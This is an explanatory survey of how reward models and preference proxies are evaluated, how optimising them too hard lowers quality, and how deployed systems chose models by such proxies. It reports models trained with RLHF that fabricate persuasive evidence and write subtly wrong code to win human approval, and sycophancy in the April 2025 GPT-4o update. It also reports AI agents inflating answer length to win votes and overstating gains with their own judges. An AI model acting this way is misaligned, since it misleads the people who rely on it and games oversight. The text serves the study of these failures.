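Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models in place of people to avoid the cost of human votes. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the "golden" standard, with the other nine as proxies for it. This gave 90 pairs in which the researchers knew the simulated human preferences exactly.

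For each pair they measured how much of the possible improvement survived when training used the proxy:

share of gain kept = (score after training on the proxy − starting score) / (score after training on the golden model − starting score)

All scores here come from the golden model. Suppose a model starts with a score of 1.0. If training on the golden model raises its score to 3.0 and training on the proxy raises it to 2.5, then training on the proxy achieves 75% of the gain from training on the golden model.

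For best-of-n, a proxy's pairwise agreement with the golden model had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain it kept. For PPO, the correlation was 0.61. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) stress that proxies with nearly the same agreement sometimes kept very different shares of the gain.

That spread is informative because simple noise would not produce it. Suppose a proxy's score is the golden score plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Agreement a then fixes how much of an apparent advantage is real:

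real share of the advantage = sin²(π(a − ½))

With 75% agreement, a response that the proxy scores one point above average is really half a point above average. With 67% agreement, it is only about a quarter of a point above. Some of the best-of-n results were far from what this relationship predicts, so even reward models trained on randomly flipped labels developed systematic errors that agreement alone could not reveal.

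Wen and colleagues also tried to find a test set that predicts better. Taking the test responses from the model that the developer plans to train raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The quality of the responses mattered more. Comparisons of excellent with middling responses best predicted the results of PPO, which pushes a model towards high-quality responses. Comparisons of middling with poor responses were better for best-of-n.

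Agreement on prompts about one subject predicted results on that subject well only for best-of-n, where the correlation for coding was 0.72. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics was 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the model answers others. Giving each test prompt five responses instead of two raised the overall correlations by 0.02 to 0.03.

The 90 pairs provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would, because they reuse ten reward models with the same ancestry and data. Reward models from different companies differ in many more ways, so agreement might predict less among them.

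### Scores in the right order but too close together

Pairwise agreement depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but PPO and related methods also use the size of the scores. They raise the probability of a response according to how far its score is above the average for that prompt, so if all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the model being trained barely changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out the consequences mathematically. Their key quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, over the responses the language model is likely to write. Suppose it writes four responses equally often, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. A reward model that scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them all correctly, with a variance of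 0.000125. Another that scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0 swaps B and C, but its variance is 0.125, a thousand times higher.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. In the example, this minimum time is ten times longer for the reward model with perfect agreement. The result holds for any measure of improvement, including true quality and the reward model's own score.

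Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so developers usually put reward models on a common scale first. Even then, a reward model may separate sensible answers from gibberish by a wide margin but give all the sensible answers much the same score. A language model that still produces some gibberish will learn quickly from such a reward model, while a better one will learn slowly. No single rating of a reward model can therefore be right for every developer.

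In the most extreme case, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a language model arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The proof assumes a much simplified language model, with a separate adjustable number for each possible response. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with real models of up to 8 billion parameters support the general point. In some of them, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

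Reward variance cannot explain the ratings in Frick and colleagues' experiment, because they used each reward model only to rank 16 responses and did not use the scores in DPO training. Best-of-n also needs only the ranking. Their experiment therefore tested pairwise agreement under favourable conditions, and pairwise agreement will probably predict less for a developer who uses PPO, which trains on the scores themselves.

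### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong rankings also matter less than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from the same rule of training. In the simplest case, the push that a response receives is

push = probability of the response × (its score − average score)

Training makes a response rarer if it scores below average, and a somewhat wrong score rarely changes that. If the model almost never writes a response, an error in its score also has little effect, because the response's low probability makes the training update tiny. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign.

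An error in a reward model can even speed up training. Suppose the best possible response has a true score of 1, but the model being trained writes it only 1% of the time. A mediocre response has a true score of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.62, so the best response gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the mediocre one gets 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284. Training on the true scores therefore favours the mediocre response about 17 times as strongly, and the model may settle on it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the best response gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues proved that the training time saved this way grows without limit as the best response's starting probability falls.

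The same problem appeared when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to meet two requirements in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one requirement was much easier than the other and each earned half the reward, the model could learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both requirements could teach it both. This did not always happen, and partial rewards sometimes worked better.

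The most familiar harmful error is giving a high score to a bad response, because training then encourages that response. A middling score can also do harm if the model being trained already writes the bad response often, because training may also get stuck on that response.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to derive a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It accepts a pair if the reward model ranks the two responses correctly or scores the rejected one below the average score of the language model's own responses. Suppose those responses average 2.0, and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.5 and the rejected one 1.1. The ranking is wrong, but the pair is accepted because training would discourage the rejected response anyway. The measure requires sampling responses from the model that the developer wants to train, which takes far less compute than a training run.

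They tested the theory by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times over. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary agreement did, and a developer who used it to choose a reward model would usually have lost less of the possible improvement. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as the theory also suggests, did not reliably help.

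The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, so even the better measure was a poor guide. Both measures predicted even less well on RewardBench 2 than on the training prompts. The main outcome used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard for true preference. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, training with ArmoRM had produced a model only 11 points better than the original, which makes ArmoRM a doubtful substitute for human voters. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the trained models instead, but no people took part.

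### RSI Arena: ten assistants trained by AI

RSI Arena, from October 2026, compared automatic scores with human votes on ten newly trained assistants, then repeated the comparison after further training. Huang and colleagues asked ten AI models to each turn the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into a useful assistant. These AI agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version without human help. Each had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls. The instructions named no benchmark and did not mention safety.

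All ten agents produced a working assistant. They all began by training on public examples of instructions and answers, and six then used DPO or a similar method on preference data. More computation brought no clear benefit. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model had correctly answered 59 of the 60 questions in the agent's own test. People still rated that model above two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

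Huang and colleagues scored the assistants on 20 benchmarks. They measured each assistant's progress as the share of the gap it closed between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant built on the same base, and took the median over 12 benchmarks. People also compared the assistants in blind votes, at a conference and online. Of the 1,291 votes accepted in the first stage, 795 counted towards the ratings. The rest were excluded mainly because they came from conversations with web search.

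In the second stage, each agent received the conversations in which people had voted on its own model (213 to 276 per agent) and had three more days to improve the model. A new round of voting followed. NVIDIA Instruct was the fixed comparison in both rounds, so the table gives each assistant's style-controlled rating minus NVIDIA Instruct's.

| Agent | Benchmark progress, stage 1 | Change in stage 2 (points) | Rating gap, stage 1 | Rating gap, stage 2 | Median answer length (tokens) |
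|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | +11 | +1 | +7 | 519, then 305 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | −18 | −92 | −24 | 342, then 460 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | −2 | −70 | −61 | 523, then 414 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | −1 | −56 | −46 | 454, then 401 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | +3 | −156 | −96 | 269, then 375 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | +4 | −69 | −83 | 335, then 322 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | +4 | −207 | −35 | 61, then 508 |
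| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | +3 | −113 | −68 | 358, then 382 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 0 | −112 | −125 | 394, then 468 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | +1 | −160 | −62 | 326, then 322 |

In the first stage, benchmark scores agreed fairly well with human ratings. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the unadjusted ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones. Benchmarks that use an LLM judge to rate chat answers correlated most strongly with the unadjusted ratings, at 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard. Two competition mathematics tests did not help predict the ratings, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.30. The assistant trained by Muse Spark scored 66.7 on one of these tests, three times NVIDIA Instruct's score, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. Its reasoning was long and hidden from people, and it often gave them a short or hurried answer.

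Median answer length alone correlated at 0.78 with the unadjusted ratings, slightly higher than the 12 benchmarks together. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, compared with about 60% in the PPE benchmark. The gap in quality between long and short answers was probably larger here, since some assistants often replied with a sentence or two. When the longer answer was less than 1.2 times the length of the other, it won only 57% of the time.

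The style coefficients show how unstable such effects are. Huang and colleagues fitted them separately to the votes of each stage:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Stage 1 (95% interval) | Stage 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
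| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

Bold text seemed to matter in the first stage but not at all in the second, days later. The intervals are wide, so chance may explain much of that difference. In both stages, adjusting for style erased NVIDIA Instruct's lead over the Astra-trained assistant.

Benchmark results matched people's preferences less closely in the second stage. The correlation between benchmark progress and the style-controlled rating fell to 0.30, although WildBench scores still correlated with it at 0.79. Changes in progress and rating from one stage to the next were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19. The DeepSeek-trained assistant gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress. The MiniMax-trained one gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in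 a format the scoring programs could read. Leaving out the MiniMax-trained assistant brings the correlation close to zero.

A sample of ten assistants is too small to show that benchmark gains and human preference are unrelated. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.19 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, and most of the benchmark changes were only a few points. A developer can conclude that a small benchmark gain is weak evidence of a better-liked model, and small gains are what developers most often have to base decisions on.

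Huang and colleagues also report that eight of the ten assistants narrowed their gap to NVIDIA Instruct, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. This evidence is weaker than it appears because NVIDIA Instruct joined the first round late, and its rating there has an interval of 990 to 1,200. If that rating was 28 points too high, the median gain disappears. Such an error would shift all ten changes equally, so it would not affect the correlation of −0.19.

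The votes may not have caused the gains either. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the third-largest gain without training on its votes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the largest gain. It trained on the answers people had preferred, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. Another chose prompts and checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did. But the Step-trained assistant gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length, so people were also responding to other improvements.

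Three agents used an LLM judge to check their new models on the conversations they had received, and all three counted more wins than losses. GPT-6 Astra counted 20 wins and 13 losses against its first-stage model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro counted 5 wins and 1 loss against an earlier version, and Kimi K3 counted 8 wins and 4 losses when it re-judged conversations its model had lost. In the human votes, these assistants' gaps to NVIDIA Instruct changed by +6, −14 and −13 points respectively. The judges' samples were too small to show a real improvement, and the changes in the human votes are within the margin of error.

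Higher human ratings could also come with less safe behaviour. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower scores are safer. The MiniMax-trained assistant's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 in the same stage that its human rating rose by 68 points, while three other assistants became safer. Voters who ask ordinary questions have no chance to notice such a change.

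## What happens to quality as a proxy is optimised harder

A reward model that improves output quality when choosing among four responses may reduce it when choosing among a thousand. This depends more on whether the model's errors are concentrated among its highest scores than on how many errors it makes.

### Selection arithmetic

Suppose a proxy's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality as people judge it, and both are normally distributed. A response that the proxy scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, half a standard deviation better than average. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the response with the highest proxy score out of 16 raises human-judged quality by an average of 0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.88 standard deviations. This is half the gain from perfect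 selection, even though a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 misranks one pair in three. Increasing the sample size further brings diminishing gains, but under these assumptions it never lowers average quality.

Now suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw the proxy cannot detect, such as confidently answering a question the user didn't ask. The proxy scores these responses above all others, but people rate them two standard deviations below average.

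| Responses sampled | Gain without the flaw | Chance that a flawed response wins | Gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 2% | 0.84 |
| 64 | 1.17 | 6% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 63% | −0.67 |

At n = 16 the flaw hardly matters, but at n = 1,000 the selected response is worse than a random one. An ordinary agreement test would miss the flaw because only one random pair in 500 contains a flawed response. Agreement drops by about 0.1 percentage points, and a developer would need roughly half a million test pairs to distinguish that drop from chance. Harm-aware accuracy, which uses samples of the model's own responses, would also miss a flaw this rare unless the samples were large.

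### Summaries chosen by ROUGE and by a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then used it to train language models with PPO. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

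The same researchers tested stronger selection, using best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, a word-overlap score that was then the standard automatic measure of summaries. Quality deteriorated much faster when they selected summaries with ROUGE. So two proxies can both be useful under mild selection, but one can fail much sooner as selection gets stronger.

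To limit the problem in training, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score r:

training reward = r − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

If the trained model writes a response 20 times as often as the original did, and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 20, or 0.15. The penalty discourages the model from writing kinds of response that were absent from the reward model's training data. It also keeps the model from writing nearly the same response every time.

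### Curves that rise and then fall

Tracing the whole curve with human votes would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the resulting quality with the gold model.

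The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with PPO. If d is the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gain = α√d − βd

reinforcement learning: gain = √d × (α − β log √d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty size above.) For best-of-n, the gain peaks at √d = α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is four times its value at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 6.25 and returns to zero when d is 25.

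For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

d = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 5.91 | 10.0 |

In the example, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take nearly 200 billion. The number of samples needed is usually enough to keep best-of-n from going far past the peak. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since the divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

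Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised harder before quality fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy than a smaller one did, perhaps because it was better to begin with. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

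The KL penalty kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Ending the training early would have worked as well. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

PPO also needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement and the same decline. Frick and colleagues claim that sampling 32 responses produces about as much divergence as PPO usually does. Even if so, best-of-32 can exploit a proxy's errors more than PPO does at the same divergence.

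### Why the curve turns down

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's score cannot explain the decline, because it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's. For quality to fall, either the noise must sometimes be extreme or the proxy must become systematically wrong about the responses it scores highest. Gao and colleagues think the second is mostly responsible. Their example is a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data.

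*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as a mismatch between the responses in the reward model's training data and those the language model writes as it changes. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, its best fit to the old responses is generally not its best fit to the new ones, and collecting more votes on the old responses cannot remove that difference.

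Their remedy is to refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to old votes on responses that the current model is likely to write. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one response in a pair and half as likely to write the other, that pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. This improved on standard PPO and DPO in a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new votes. But it can only reweight responses that people have already compared, so it offers little help if the model starts writing something quite new. Collecting votes on the new responses would help. Gao and colleagues calculate that fresh rounds of votes should delay the decline under reinforcement learning, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round.

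Small errors in the reward can also have large effects when responses are nearly tied. Suppose an honest answer deserves a score of 1.00 and a flattering one 0.99. If the reward model overrates flattery by 0.02, the flattering answer scores highest, and a model that fully maximises the score will always give it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that a small change in reward can cause this kind of abrupt change in behaviour when several actions are equally good or nearly so. Rewarding the model for keeping its choices varied makes its behaviour change smoothly with the reward, but also makes it more random.

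### How far more comparisons move the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(d, log(1 + 2pM)))

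M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit, d, applies even to a perfect proxy. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in this simplified case, give no information about any others. If on average 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, a developer can do no better than pick the best of those.

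Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests how to set the optimisation strength, since doubling the comparisons raises the useful divergence by at most log 2, which in best-of-n corresponds to about twice as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score it could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The results for that proxy barely distinguish the two logarithmic versions, but the square root fitted better for the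 larger proxies. The logarithmic pattern held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The experiment didn't use human judgements, and people's preferences may be less regular than a reward model's.

### PACE: predicting the gain from repeated ratings

All these curves could be seen only after the optimisation. PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), a method from October 2026, predicts the start of the curve in advance. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) imagine a developer who has several human ratings for each of 300 responses and must decide whether to generate 1,000 more responses for a reward model to choose from.

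PACE represents optimisation as a gradual reweighting of a fixed set of responses. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^(t × proxy score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger t means stronger optimisation. For a given KL divergence from the original probabilities, this reweighting achieves the highest possible average proxy score.

Take three equally likely responses with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2, which people rate 3, 4 and 4. With t = 0.5, their probabilities become 19%, 31% and 51%. The average human rating rises from 3.67 to 3.81, a gain of 0.147, at a divergence of 0.078. PACE approximates such gains with this law, where Q(d) is the average human rating at divergence d:

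Q(d) = Q(0) + A√d + Bd

Write Z for a response's proxy score, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and J for its human rating minus the average rating. Then

A = √2 × mean(J × Z)

B = mean(J × Z²) − ⅔ × mean(J × Z) × mean(Z³)

A measures how strongly human ratings rise with the proxy's score. B corrects for curvature. It is negative when ratings rise more slowly towards the top of the proxy's range, and its second term adjusts for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. In the example, A is 0.577 and B is −0.167, because the top-scoring response is no better than the middle one. The law predicts a gain of 0.149, close to the true 0.147, while A alone predicts 0.162.

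If proxy scores and human ratings are jointly normal, B is zero and the law reduces to the selection arithmetic above. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.71√d standard deviations. At the divergence of best-of-16, this is 0.96, slightly more than the 0.88 from best-of-16 itself, because exponential reweighting gains more per unit of divergence.

Estimating A and B takes repeated ratings because a single rating mixes a response's quality with the quirks of one rater. In some tests, Choi and colleagues used one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the other raters as the measure of quality. In others, they used a model as the proxy and all the human ratings to measure quality. B is harder to estimate than A. On one dataset of summaries, adding a second expert's rating cut the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043.

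To test the predictions, they estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits. The table gives results at d = 0.10. Each dataset has its own rating scale.

| Dataset and proxy | Average true gain | Average error with A and B | Average error with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 |
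| Summaries, GPT-4o as judge | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 |

The errors were 4% to 17% of the true gain, so the predictions would be useful to a developer. A prediction based only on how consistently people rated the items had an average error of 0.1508 with the GPT-4o judge, more than twice the true gain. But PACE did no better than simpler alternatives, such as fitting the same two-term curve directly to the 30% of rated items. The tests also split the data by item rather than by rater, so they do not show how well the predictions would hold for people whose ratings were not used to make them.

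The law has the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. But Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data that reached well past the peak, while PACE works out only how the curve starts. A negative B therefore shows only that the gain is beginning to level off. In the example with three responses, the formula puts the peak at d = 3, but d reaches only 1.1 even when the top response gets all the probability.

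Choi and colleagues checked their main results only up to a divergence of d = 0.10, with some tests reaching 0.20. Choosing between two responses, the mildest form of best-of-n, already has a divergence of 0.19, and best-of-16 has 18 times the 0.10 limit. Of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined, only four fell within the checked range. PACE can therefore help with gentle reweighting, but not yet with the amounts of selection that developers commonly use.

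Actual training also gained less than the theory allows. The researchers trained a small language model with DPO on 968 pairs labelled by one reward model, and used a second reward model in place of human raters. At an average divergence of 0.04, the gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that exponential reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence. PACE's prediction was off by 0.017 on average, hardly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain.

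### Best-of-K curves for correct answers

The PPE benchmark includes a test of selection at strengths developers use in practice. Frick and colleagues took questions whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and exact instructions. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per question. The researchers removed most questions on which nearly all responses were right or nearly all were wrong, leaving 2,555 questions with 81,760 responses.

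Each reward model has a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the response it scores highest among K randomly chosen ones is correct, for every K from 1 to 32. The curve is flat if the model scores at random and rises if the model is good. A curve that rises and then falls shows overoptimisation, and a developer can measure the fall by comparing the curve's highest point with its value at K = 32.

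On the coding questions, many reward models selected worse programs as K grew. Some did worse than chance even when choosing between one correct and one incorrect program. InternLM2-7B picked the correct one 44% of the time and Nemotron 49%. If half of all programs are correct, choosing between two with 44% accuracy gives a correct program 47% of the time (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.44), so selection is worse than picking at random even at K = 2. A reward model that is right on most pairs can also select worse programs at larger K if it misjudges the programs it scores highest.

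But the language model trained with InternLM2-7B did well with Arena's voters, who may rarely have run the code they voted on. A best-of-K curve for correct code can show problems with coding, but it doesn't predict how popular a model will be overall.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

If voters do not run the code, their votes are themselves only a proxy for its quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF can raise human approval without improving the answers. The study used two tasks with known correct results. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

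They trained small models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise. This imitated their human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

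Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. None of them knew whether each answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The last column counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
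|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

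The trained models became better at appearing correct. They fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test suite and the earlier model's passed 58%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

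In the programming task, evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). The reward was therefore a better proxy for people's approval than for the correct code they wanted. An agreement test against human votes would have favoured it over a reward that measured correctness.

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later cast doubt on how typical the training was. They found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, from an average of 5,000, and estimated that nearly nine in ten of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. A model trained this way could still learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right. In the programming tasks, the code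 truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment that used Arena votes, but this time gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages therefore account for much of the improvement, but the other changes mattered too.

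The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about RLHF in general. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, and their findings don't change how the evaluators judged these outputs. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the evaluators had three minutes. Neither team varied the time limit, so it is unclear how much longer people would have needed to catch the errors.

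## Deployed systems where a proxy guided the choice of model

Companies also rely on preference proxies when deciding which model millions of people will use. Records of those decisions involve real users and consequences, but they are harder to interpret than experiments. When a company gives everyone the same model, it has no control group to show how they would have responded to another. The people who describe what happened also tend to have a stake in it. OpenAI and Meta wrote the main accounts of their own systems, and the best-known critique of Arena came mostly from researchers at a company whose models Arena ranks.

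### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good before the release. So did the A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and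 style. No check in the release process measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it had seemed to like it.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

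A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If either new signal gets 20% of the total weight and the main signal keeps 80%, the honest answer still leads by 0.14 points (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If both new signals get 20% each, the main signal keeps only 60%, and the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3). Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

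The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against this fault because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which training had already rewarded. If users give a thumbs-up to flattering responses, both training and the test will favour flattery. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but they had only a general impression to weigh against the test results.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good. OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter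 account published a few days earlier, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Neither account gives the A/B results or the weight of the new signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The accounts show that good proxy scores helped a bad model pass review, but they don't show how much of the sycophancy came from training on clicks.

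### Meta's model of "love" reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used a similar method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add by holding down on a message. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. When the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks.

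The training data consisted of a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns and a label for whether it got a heart. Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. They built the model from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

On later conversations, the model scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. The two replies usually come from different conversations, so this figure does not measure pairwise agreement. People often add a heart when saying goodbye, so the model can do well by detecting friendly endings, even if it cannot identify the better of two replies to the same message.

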